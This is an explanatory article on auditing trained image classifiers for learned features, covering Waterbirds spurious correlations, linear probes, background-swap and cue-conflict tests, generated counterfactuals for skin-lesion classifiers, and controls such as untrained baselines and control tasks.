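# How to find out which features a trained vision model has learned

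## What it means to say a vision model has learned a feature

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture, as a grid of pixel values, and returns a label. Its makers train it on labelled pictures, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. They do not write rules for telling the labels apart. They then measure its accuracy on a test set of pictures they held back. A high score means that the network is using something in the pictures that goes with the label. The score doesn't show what that something is, but researchers have developed a range of methods for finding out.

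The standard small example is the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto scenery from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, are labeled waterbirds, and all other species are labeled landbirds. The background is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have a water background and 95% of the landbirds have a land background. The bird is called a core feature because it defines the label, while the background is a spurious feature, meaning that it only accompanies the label in the training data.

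| Bird | Background | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

Sagawa and colleagues give the total, 4,795, and the size of the smallest group, 56 waterbirds on land. The other three sizes come from *ExMap* (2024), and only the assignment above fits both the 56 and the 95% rule. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the same four sizes but assigns them to the groups in a different order. That order would make waterbirds on water the largest group, which contradicts the original description.

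A model that ignored the bird and answered "waterbird" whenever the background was water would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 images in this mix, or 95%. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, in the ordinary way, and it averaged 97.3% on test images weighted to the same mix, only about two points better. Its worst-group accuracy, on the combination of bird and background where it did worst, was 60.0%. The two measures can move in opposite directions. When they trained a model to minimise its loss on the worst group, with a strong penalty on large weights, its average was slightly lower, at 96.6%, but its worst-group accuracy was 84.6%.

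The ordinary model may have learned birds as well as backgrounds, despite its 60%. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 of their own on Waterbirds-style data and got 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the usual test images. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same model reached 93.7%. They then trained another model on data with every waterbird on water and every landbird on land. It scored 38.4% on the usual images and 94% on grey. Both models could tell the birds apart quite well, so the failure must lie in how they used that information.

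### Layers, representations and directions

A network computes in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the previous layer into new numbers. Each new number is called an activation, and the full list of activations that a layer produces for an image is that layer's representation of the image. In a ResNet-50, the last representation before the output has 2,048 entries. The final stage, the readout, is usually linear, meaning that for each label it multiplies every entry by a weight and adds up the products. The model predicts the label with the highest total. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) write the model as *m = h ∘ e*, where *e* turns the image into a representation and *h*, the readout, turns the representation into a label.

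A feature here means a property of images that these internal values may track, such as "striped" or "water in the background". Researchers commonly look for a feature as a direction, which is a weighted combination of activations that is high for images with the property and low for the rest. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) found a direction for snakes this way in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*. They froze the first few layers of a trained network, ran pictures with and without snakes through them, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets of representations. The classifier's weights form a vector that points in the snake direction. A small classifier like this, which an auditor trains after the model and keeps separate from it, is called a probe.

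A toy version of Waterbirds shows how the readout affects the answer. Its representation has two entries, *b*, which is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and *g*, which is +1 for water and −1 for land. A readout that outputs "waterbird" whenever *b* + 3*g* is above zero gets both large groups right. For a waterbird on land, it computes 1 − 3 = −2 and wrongly outputs "landbird". On a grey background, *g* is 0, so the total is 1 and the readout correctly outputs "waterbird". In a real network, the strengths vary from image to image, so the model gets some of the conflicting cases right. The toy is otherwise fairly realistic, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that the model's score for a Waterbirds image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

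If *w* is the readout's weight vector for a label and *v* is a feature's direction, moving the representation a distance *t* along *v* changes that label's score by *t*(*w·v*). If *w·v* is zero for every label, moving along *v* doesn't change the output, even though a probe may decode the feature perfectly.

The idea that each feature is one direction is a working assumption that sometimes fits badly. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) blended faint textures into the backgrounds of bird photographs without changing any bird pixels. If each change of texture had a single direction, it would shift every image's representation the same way. But at the last pooled layer, the average shift accounted for only 1.52% of the energy (roughly, the squared size) of the response, and the rest depended on the image. Traces of the background were still recognisable in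 separate blocks of activations, so the information was present but not captured by a single fixed direction.

### Present, acquired and used

"The model has learned this feature" can mean three different things.

- The feature is *present* if a probe can decode it from a representation.
- It is *acquired* if training put it there or strengthened it.
- It is *used* if changing it changes the output.

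*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a paper on auditing benchmarks, defines parts of this precisely. Here φ(*O*) is the representation of an input *O*, and *M* is the feature. The representation encodes *M* if the two share more than a small threshold of information, *I*(φ(*O*); *M*) > δ. *M* is decodable if some probe *R* from a permitted family predicts it from φ(*O*) with an expected error below a tolerance ε. The model *f* uses *M* if *P*(*f*(*O*) | do(*M* = *m*₁)) differs from *P*(*f*(*O*) | do(*M* = *m*₂)) for some pair of values, where "do" means setting the feature by hand rather than selecting images that happen to have it.

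Whether a feature is present therefore always depends on the kind of probe used. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) built a feature from the parity of binary inputs (whether the number of ones is odd or even). The inputs completely determine this feature, but a linear probe on them can't detect it because no weighted sum computes parity. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how several disciplines talk about representation, also concludes that a "usable format" depends on assumptions about the decoder. So a failed linear probe does not show that the information is missing or that later layers don't use it.

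A feature can be decodable from a vision model that never learned it. Hermann and Lampinen generated images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, and trained linear probes on networks with random weights. Colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet (an early image network), and from an untrained ResNet-50. On a second dataset, of large letters made out of small letters, probes on the untrained AlexNet identified the large letter and the small ones each more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. Training then made whichever feature the task required easier to decode and the others harder, though these mostly stayed above chance. Even a feature that predicted the label perfectly could become harder to decode. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, training made colour nearly perfectly decodable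 but made shape harder to decode at two of AlexNet's layers.

A probe's accuracy on a trained model therefore does not by itself show that training produced the feature. To test that, one can compare it with an untrained baseline, which is the same measurement on the same architecture with random weights. One can also repeat the measurement during training. *Shape or Texture* (2021) did this with a ResNet-50 and found that the share of last-stage activations encoding shape grew, while the share encoding texture shrank.

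Random weights are not always the right baseline for judging whether a model has learned a feature. The Waterbirds models described above all started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs that includes many birds. Izmailov and colleagues add satellite and X-ray datasets to their study partly because those images are so unlike ImageNet's that a model cannot simply rely on features it already has. In *ModelDiff* (2022), models with ImageNet pretraining averaged 89.1% on Waterbirds, and models without it averaged 63.9%. The pretrained models also tended to treat a human face in the background as a sign of a landbird, a spurious feature that pretraining introduced. A claim that a model acquired a feature should therefore name the stage of training it refers to. For the Waterbirds stage, the baseline is the ImageNet model before any training on Waterbirds.

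It is harder still to find which training images were responsible for a feature. Konz and colleagues estimated which images mattered most for the snake direction, removed the top 10,000, retrained their networks, and found that probes detected snakes as well as before. They took this as evidence that networks learn a concept from many examples rather than a special few. That seems plausible for snakes. But they got the same result for a much simpler concept, the transition from fine detail to smooth surface, which a network might represent even with little training. Probing an untrained network would help to distinguish these explanations.

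A model can also learn a feature and not use it. Kirichenko and colleagues give a cleaner example of this than Waterbirds, where the readout underweights the bird but does not ignore it. Their images had two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, the spurious feature, and the bottom half showed the core feature, which was a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the version. When the top half matched the label in every training image, the model always followed it, and worst-group accuracy on images with mismatched halves was 0%. A linear probe on the model's last convolutional layer could still decode the bottom half well for the digits and clothes, but not for the cars and trucks, the hardest version. They report a further baseline to confirm that training had produced a real representation of the core feature. Because the model already represents that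 feature, retraining only the readout on images where the correlation does not hold can repair it.

The same gap appears in newer systems. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) covers six vision-language models, which pass an image encoder's output to a language model, and focuses on questions where the answer hardly changes when the image does. For every model, a linear probe on the encoder could distinguish altered from unaltered images, and its accuracy was 0.66 to 0.71 higher than the share of answers that changed. This difference somewhat overstates the gap, because a two-way probe can score about 0.5 by guessing. Detecting that an image has changed is also easier than extracting what the question asks about. Still, some of the information clearly reached the encoder and had no effect on the answer.

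The same problem arises in neuroscience. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from signals across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

### Which evidence supports which claim

| Evidence | What the auditor does | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
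|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | Changes the background, keeps the bird, compares outputs | Used | Where in the network the feature sits; whether the edit changed something else as well |
| Probes | Trains a small classifier on one layer | Present; also acquired, if the baseline scores lower | Whether the output depends on the feature |
| Attribution maps | Scores each pixel or region for its contribution to one output | None alone; they suggest what to edit | Which property of the region matters |
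| Recovered features | Splits activations into directions that nobody named in advance | Present, once someone has checked the name on new images | Whether training produced them; whether the output depends on them |
| Interventions on activations | Adds or removes a direction inside the network | Used, at that layer | Whether other pathways make up for the change |

None of these methods is reliable without a control. In 2009 researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. The usual analysis found that some of its brain signals predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for the number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks, where attribution maps, probes, recovered features and some causal methods have all produced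 plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It uses the term "estimand/claim mismatch" for the error of measuring one thing and claiming another, such as reporting a probe result as proof that the network computes the concept.

Interventions come closest to testing whether the output depends on the feature, which is usually the claim that matters, but a negative result is weak evidence that it does not. Networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same output. If an intervention removes one, another may compensate, so an unchanged output does not prove that the feature was unused.

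### The order of an audit

An audit should go through four steps, in this order. The example is a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds.

1. State the claim, including which of the three kinds it is and which output it concerns. "The predicted label depends on whether the background is land or water" is a claim about use. A claim about the model's scores would be weaker, since scores can shift without the label changing.
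2. Choose a test that bears on that kind of claim. Here, paste each test bird onto a land background and a water background and count how often the label flips.
3. Choose a control that repeats the procedure without the feature. Here, swap one land background for another. This also replaces most of the pixels and leaves the same cut-out edges around the bird, but land stays land.
4. Say in advance which result would refute the claim. Here, it fails if swaps between land and water flip the label no more often than swaps within land, allowing for chance.

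The fourth step has to come before the measurement, because an auditor can always try another layer, probe or threshold, and with enough attempts something will pass, as it did for the salmon.

The claim that training on Waterbirds strengthened the model's distinction between waterbirds and landbirds needs a different test from pasting birds onto new backgrounds. This test trains a probe for bird type on the model's last representation, using images where bird and background are unrelated. The control is the same probe on the ImageNet model from before the Waterbirds training. If the earlier model scores as high, this test doesn't support the claim, however well the finished model tells the birds apart.

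## Changing the image to see what the output depends on

To test a model by pasting a bird onto a new background, an auditor only needs to be able to run the model and read its outputs. The auditor doesn't need the weights, the representations or the training data.

The auditor first names a suspected feature, then makes pairs of images that differ in that feature and, as far as possible, in nothing else. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, give a simple measure of the change for each pair. Let *c* be the class that the model predicts for the original image *x*, and let *z_c* be the model's score for that class before it converts its scores into probabilities. If *x*′ is the same image without the feature, the effect is

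Δ(*x*) = *z_c*(*x*) − *z_c*(*x*′).

A positive value means that the feature was raising the predicted class's score, even if removing it doesn't change the label. If a service returns only probabilities, the auditor can instead track the difference between two classes' scores, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

Wang and Lu discard pairs where the edit failed, changed other content substantially or left obvious marks. Any auditor should do the same, preferably before looking at the outputs. They also discard pairs where Δ is below a threshold, because they want to trace how an influence passes through the network's layers. An auditor measuring how much a model relies on a feature has to keep those pairs, since dropping the small effects would inflate the average.

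Almost any edit changes the output a little, so the estimate of the feature's effect is the average change from the main edit minus the average change from a control edit of about the same size, such as swapping one land background for another.

### A background swap with its control

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) changed the backgrounds of photographs to test how much a model's output depends on them. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and fish, with 450 test images in each. They then cut out the main object and pasted it onto a background from another image. In the main edit, the background came from a randomly chosen class. In the control, it came from the object's own class. Both edits leave the same kind of pasted edges, but only the random backgrounds break the link between background and label.

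| | ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes | ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original images | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Accuracy with a same-class background (control) | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Accuracy with a random-class background | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Total drop with random backgrounds | 20.7 points | 19.9 points |
| Drop in the control | 6.4 points | 13.9 points |
| Difference, due to the background's class | 14.3 points | 6.0 points |

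The two models look almost equally dependent on backgrounds until the control shows that the first is more than twice as dependent as the second. Most of the second model's drop in accuracy comes from the cutting and pasting. With 4,050 test images, the standard error of each difference is about one point or less, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The subtraction assumes that pasting reduces accuracy equally whichever background the object lands on. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the model trained on all of ImageNet relied less on backgrounds. They found no evidence that its finer classes or its larger training set was the reason.

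They also trained a model on images with random backgrounds, so the backgrounds could not help it identify the object. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8% across the five test sets that kept the correct object. This is a useful check on the test itself, because changing the background should have little effect on a model trained this way.

An average over backgrounds can hide the large effects of particular ones. One study searched for the worst background for each object and found that 87.5% of objects had at least one that made the model output the background's class. A single insect background did this to about half of the non-insect objects. An auditor should decide beforehand whether the claim is about typical backgrounds or the worst ones.

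### Setting two cues against each other

Putting a waterbird on land makes two features, the bird and the background, point to different labels. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used this design to test whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), such as AlexNet and ResNet-50, recognise objects by shape or by texture.

They first removed texture by testing networks on black silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did much worse than people, but they had trained on photographs and might have failed because the images were unfamiliar rather than because texture was missing. To avoid this problem, the researchers used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat covered in elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these images in 16 categories, using source pictures that all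 four of their networks classified correctly.

When an image combined the shape of one category with the texture of another, a ResNet-50 chose the texture's category 77.9% of the time and the shape's 22.1%, while people chose the shape's 95.9% of the time. These figures leave out answers that matched neither cue, and a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet have a strong texture bias. The architecture doesn't make this bias inevitable. When they trained a ResNet-50 on a copy of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, the share of shape answers rose to 81%.

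This became the standard view for several years. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the transferred textures also carry colour and pieces of outline from their source. The texture fills the background as well as the object, so the network gets more of it. People in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the categories, which may have biased them towards shape. A more basic objection is that a conflict test shows which cue the model follows when cues disagree, and it can follow a cue because that cue is conspicuous rather than because the model needs it.

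### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut the image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling a 6×6 grid also broke up local shape, the outlines of parts. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces while mostly keeping edges, and removed colour by converting to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the same 800 pictures. The table gives accuracy on the edited pictures as a share of accuracy on the unedited ones.

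| | 3×3 shuffle (overall shape) | 6×6 shuffle (local shape) | Smoothing (texture) | Greyscale (colour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on images with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

They conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that better training greatly reduces this dependence.

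The evidence for the first part is weak because the edits removed unequal amounts. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left 52% of the texture, whereas the 6×6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A basic ResNet-50 may have coped better with smoothing than with shuffling simply because about half the texture remained. Stronger smoothing would not solve this, since it can also remove shape: an ordinary blur cut texture to 35% but shape to 66%. The researchers acknowledge that their edits reduce features rather than eliminate them, and that shuffling adds block edges. They also chose most of the pictures because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, and such pictures may contain more spare cues than usual.

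Part of the dispute is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many bottles side by side as a texture, but under the newer definitions, the outline of each bottle would be local shape. The two studies agree more than their titles suggest, since the basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the overall shape was broken into nine shuffled pieces. This network seems to have relied heavily on local detail and much less on the arrangement of the whole object, though it is less clear whether to call that detail texture or shape.

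Even with perfect edits, the two designs can give opposite answers about the same model. In the toy version of Waterbirds, the readout outputs "waterbird" when *b* + 3*g* is above zero, where *b* stands for the bird and *g* for the background. When the bird and background conflict, the background always determines the output, so a conflict test makes the model look completely dependent on backgrounds. When they agree, the auditor can remove either the background, by setting *g* to 0, or the bird, and the model still gives the right label every time. A removal test that measures accuracy therefore makes the model look dependent on neither.

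The scores are more informative here. For a waterbird on water, removing the background lowers the total from 4 to 1, while removing the bird lowers it only to 3. Removing both at once would also reveal the problem, because neither cue would remain. Burgert and colleagues weakened two cues at a time in a further experiment on everyday photographs. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and very low when only colour remained. This supports their view better than the single removals do, although the unequal strength of the edits is still a problem.

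The features a model relies on also depend on the kind of images it was trained on. Researchers trained ResNet-50s on five datasets of everyday photographs, five of medical images and five of remote-sensing images. The models trained on everyday photographs were the most sensitive to losing local shape. The medical models depended more on colour, and the remote-sensing models more on texture. An auditor therefore can't learn much about a particular model from a general claim that CNNs do or don't have a texture bias.

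### Generated counterfactual images

Some properties are very hard to edit by hand. For example, no ordinary filter can add an irregular network of pigment to a mole without altering something else. An image generator can produce a counterfactual image, which is a version of a photograph that gets a different output from the classifier. The auditor can then look at what changed.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used this approach to audit five skin-lesion classifiers, two of them from phone apps, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. They tested how the classifiers separate melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

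For each classifier, they trained generators that take a photograph and a target output and return an altered photograph. Each generator was trained to make the altered photograph look real, to make the classifier produce the target output, and to keep enough of the original that the generator can roughly reconstruct it. From each photograph, they made two versions, one that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant. The researchers compared these versions with each other rather than with the original, so that any mark the generator leaves on all its images would appear in both.

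They also fixed a flaw in an earlier version of the technique, which assessed the realism of a "malignant" image by comparing it only with real photographs that got a similar output from the classifier. This pushed the generator to add anything common in those photographs, even if it didn't affect the classifier's output. The new version removes that pressure by comparing generated images with real photographs of every kind.

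Two dermatologists separately examined the pairs and described the differences in their own words, without knowing which image was which or which classifier was involved. After each had seen 100 pairs, the team grouped the descriptions into a list to speed up work on the remaining pairs. The dermatologists could still write in anything new.

The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion. This usually made a classifier's output more malignant, and dermatologists also treat it as a warning sign. But the dermatologists also noted hair, brown spots on the surrounding skin, and a pink tint that often covered the whole image. Their effects varied between classifiers. For example, a pinker image made one classifier's output more benign and another's more malignant.

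These descriptions are good hypotheses, but the images in a pair can differ in several ways at once. Testing a description properly requires changing only the property it describes, which the team could do for colour. They shifted the colours of 20,260 photographs. Pinker images got more benign outputs from DeepDerm, a reconstruction of a well-known academic classifier, and more malignant ones from Scanoma, a phone app. Both results matched the generated pairs. The largest change from any colour shift was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, which ranges from 0 to 1.

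A change that is hard to see may still have a large effect on the classifier, so how often the dermatologists noticed a difference does not measure how strongly the classifier responds to it. How often they noticed one also depends on what the generator tends to alter.

Other groups have built similar tools for different kinds of medical image. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes StylEx, a generator trained with frozen classifiers for eye photographs and chest X-rays, including one that predicts race from an X-ray. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of generated retinal images, experts could not tell the generated colour photographs from real ones, but they identified the generated cross-sectional scans more often than chance.

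### Auditing a model through its outputs alone

DeGrave and colleagues needed each classifier's weights because their generators learn from how the output responds to small changes in the pixels. The developers of some other prominent skin classifiers declined to release their weights, so the team could not audit those classifiers.

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that uses only the classifier's output probabilities. A language model writes a short description, an image generator draws it, and the classifier returns a probability for the class under study. The program compares this probability with a running average of earlier ones and gives the language model a written instruction, such as to make small adjustments or try a different subject. The language model then revises the description. The program also scores individual words from its best descriptions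 and keeps the top five. A search for one class can run for 1,000 steps, which takes just over four hours on two high-end graphics processors at about 15 seconds per step.

For Waterbirds, the search started from "a picture of a bird", so it assumed some knowledge of the model's purpose. A separate model then described the high-scoring images. Its descriptions often included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds, which fits the bias that the dataset's makers built in. However, image generators often draw ducks on water anyway, so word counts from high-scoring images alone don't show that the classifier responds to water. The auditor could count the same words in low-scoring images, or generate the same bird with and without water and compare the classifier's probabilities.

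Carnemolla and colleagues also tested the words by using them to sort the training images into groups, then retraining a classifier to do well on the group where it was least accurate. It reached 88.6% worst-group accuracy, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% for a model trained with the true groups. The words were clearly useful, but this step needed the training images, so an outsider with access only to the outputs could not do it.

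Carnemolla and colleagues also measured how closely the words matched the class names for 30 ImageNet classes. For a ResNet-50, the average similarity was 0.64, compared with 0.03 for random words and 0.77 for CLIPDissect, a method that uses both weights and images. For a vision transformer, it was 0.49, compared with 0.27 for CLIPDissect. The search linked the "snorkel" class to water, waves and marine animals, and Carnemolla and colleagues argue that a mismatch like this can reveal a real bias in the classifier. But a low score can also mean that the search failed, and the score doesn't distinguish a biased classifier from a failed search.

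### How these tests can mislead

Replacing a forest with a lake changes the colour and brightness of most of the picture as well as the scene. Swapping one forest for another changes colour and brightness much less, so the control described earlier cannot show whether the model responds to water or just to blue. Tinting a forest blue would help to distinguish the two. The skin audit had the same problem. The malignant versions often had darker skin around the lesion, and DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the generator was changing skin tone, lighting or both. Either would be a concern for patients with dark skin, but the remedies would differ, because better control of lighting would not fix a classifier that responds to skin tone itself.

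An edited image may also be unlike anything the model saw in training. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet. Its top five guesses included the right label for 92.9% of ordinary images, but for only 16.4% of images repainted in the style of paintings. The drop may come partly from the loss of texture and partly from the strangeness of the images, and accuracy alone does not show how much each contributes. Even a blank background is unusual for a model trained on photographs. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of object recognition in different settings, uses black, white and random noise backgrounds for its object-only images. A result that holds for all three is less likely to be a reaction to one particular background.

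Unfamiliarity can also distort comparisons between models. Modern training often includes images with blocks missing, which somewhat resemble shuffled ones. Burgert and colleagues mention this as a possible influence on their results for pretrained models. Their modern ResNet-50 may have done better on the 6×6 shuffle partly because it had been trained on damaged images, not only because it relied less on local shape. It helps to check that edited images look normal to people, but a network may still respond to traces of editing that people can't see.

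The hardest problem is a feature that nobody thought to test. A skin classifier could pass every test of colour and hair and still rely on the ruler markings in some images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Generators and text searches can help an auditor find more features, but they also miss some. Carnemolla and colleagues report that their search did poorly on the "howler monkey" class, where many training images have dense foliage whose fine patterns are hard to put into words. The dermatologists in the skin audit could record only differences they noticed and could describe. The generators in that audit learned from ordinary images of skin lesions, so features that are rare in those images, such as adhesive patches, would rarely appear in the pairs, even if a classifier responded strongly to them.

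## Training a probe to see what a layer contains

Changing an image shows what a model's output depends on, but a layer may also contain information that never affects the output. An auditor who has the model's weights can look for that information by training a probe.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes as a general tool for studying neural networks. They trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of an image network, and compared these classifiers to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once. They trained the probes to predict the same classes as the network, but noted that the method works with any other labels.

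### The procedure

Suppose the feature is "water in the background" and the model is a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds.

1. Collect images and label each one 1 for water or 0 for land. Divide them into training, validation and test sets.
2. Freeze the model, so that training the probe cannot change it.
3. Run every image through the model and save the activations at one layer. For image *i*, call this list of numbers *rᵢ*.
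4. Fit a regularised logistic regression that predicts the label from *rᵢ*, using the training images.
5. Choose the strength of the regularisation on the validation images, then measure accuracy once on the test images.

The probe's estimate of the probability that an image has water in the background is

*p*(*r*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*v·r* + *k*))),

where *v* has one weight for each activation and *k* is a constant. Fitting the probe means finding the *v* and *k* that minimise

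−(1/*n*) Σ [*yᵢ* log *p*(*rᵢ*) + (1 − *yᵢ*) log(1 − *p*(*rᵢ*))] + λ‖*v*‖²,

where *yᵢ* is the label of image *i* and *n* is the number of training images. The first part is large when the probe gives the correct labels low probabilities. The second part is the regularisation, a penalty on large weights whose strength is λ. The fitted *v* is the feature's direction.

The penalty matters because a probe has so many weights. With 2,048 activations per image, a linear probe can usually separate 2,000 training images perfectly, even if their labels are random. Accuracy on the training images is therefore almost no evidence that the layer contains the feature.

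### Choosing the layer, the probe and the images

The best layer to probe depends on the feature. Konz and colleagues found that their probes for snakes were more accurate at deeper layers, while their probes for the transition from fine detail to smooth surface did best at intermediate layers. An auditor who probed only the last layer could miss a simple visual feature that the network detects early and then merges into other features.

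A linear probe measures how well a linear classifier can use the information in a layer. Alain and Bengio found that the error of probes for ImageNet's 1,000 classes fell from 94% after the first block of a trained ResNet-50 to 31% after the last. The later layers couldn't contain more information about the image than the earlier ones, because each layer computes its output from the previous one, but they had put the information into a form that a linear classifier could use.

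Part of that fall could be because the later probes received more numbers per image. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel (one type of activation, computed at every position) over the whole image, which left 256 numbers in the early blocks and 2,048 in the last ones. However, the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six successive blocks that all had 1,024 channels, so the number of channels can't be the whole explanation.

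Averaging activations over positions preserves information about how strongly the image activates each channel but discards where it does so. This is reasonable when probing for a property of the whole scene, but risky when probing for a small object. The alternative is to keep the activations at each position (each patch, in a vision transformer) separate.

A linear probe is the natural choice for the last representation, because the model's readout is also linear. At earlier layers, a linear probe may underestimate what the rest of the network can use. A nonlinear probe can detect more, but it may also compute the feature itself from information that the model never combines.

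In the probe's images, the feature should be uncorrelated with anything else the probe could use. For Waterbirds, this means equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background. Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, when they probed models that identify individual animals to see whether they could decode the animals' sex. Two of the zoos in their polar bear data had only females, so a probe could do well by recognising the enclosure. Testing on a bear that was absent from the training images didn't help, because those images still included other bears from the same zoo. They then held out whole zoos and got a perfect peak score. The test set had only two bears, so they treat the result as preliminary.

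Their gorilla data were much better, with 45,232 photographs of all ages. They tested the sex probe on gorillas that neither the model nor the probe had trained on. The probe reached 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every photograph of a male scores higher than every photograph of a female. But the test set had only 21 adults, and photographs of the same gorilla are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be with the same number of independent photographs.

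### Controls for a high score

The simplest control is to train the same probe on raw pixels. If it does as well as the probe on a layer, the network has not made the feature any easier to decode. This control can't replace the untrained baseline, because even random layers can make a feature easier to decode. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that passing the images through randomly initialised layers reduced probe error from 8% to 2%.

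For the untrained baseline, the auditor randomises the weights using the network's original initialisation method, then repeats the procedure with the same images and layer. The auditor needs to retune the regularisation because the untrained network's activations may be much larger or smaller. Random weights differ between draws, so it is best to use several draws and report the spread of results.

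A high score may also reflect the probe's ability to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a test for this in language research, described in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word an arbitrary tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising which word had which tag.

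| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do about equally well on the real task, but the large nonlinear one could learn almost anything about the words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Low selectivity doesn't show that the feature is absent either, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats it as inconclusive.

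Unlike words, photographs usually don't recur, so a version for images needs something else that does, which could be the species in Waterbirds. The auditor would sort the species into two arbitrary groups and train a probe to tell the groups apart. If this probe does as well as the one for waterbirds and landbirds, the representation distinguishes species, but there is no evidence that the representation groups them into waterbirds and landbirds. Testing on species missing from the probe's training images is stricter, because a probe can't predict which arbitrary group a new species belongs to.

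The bird version also shows a weakness of control tasks. A representation that identifies species very well makes any grouping of them easier to learn, so a better representation can lower selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection for language models, questioning the assumption that a representation can't help a probe learn random labels. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on arbitrary tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

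Another control shuffles the real labels among the images. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) did this ten times and averaged the results. With balanced labels, the average test accuracy should be close to 50%. The control is especially useful when the auditor has tried many layers and settings, because repeating that search on shuffled labels shows how high the best score can get by luck.

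Shuffling labels within groups can show how much of a probe's accuracy a confounder could explain. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed language models at successive positions in a chain of reasoning, where success was more common at earlier positions. To check that the probes detected more than the position, it shuffled labels only among states at the same position. In the Waterbirds training mix, one could similarly shuffle the bird labels separately among the images with water and those with land. A probe that relied on the background alone would still score about 95% on the shuffled labels, so a score of 97% on the real labels would be an improvement of only about two points.

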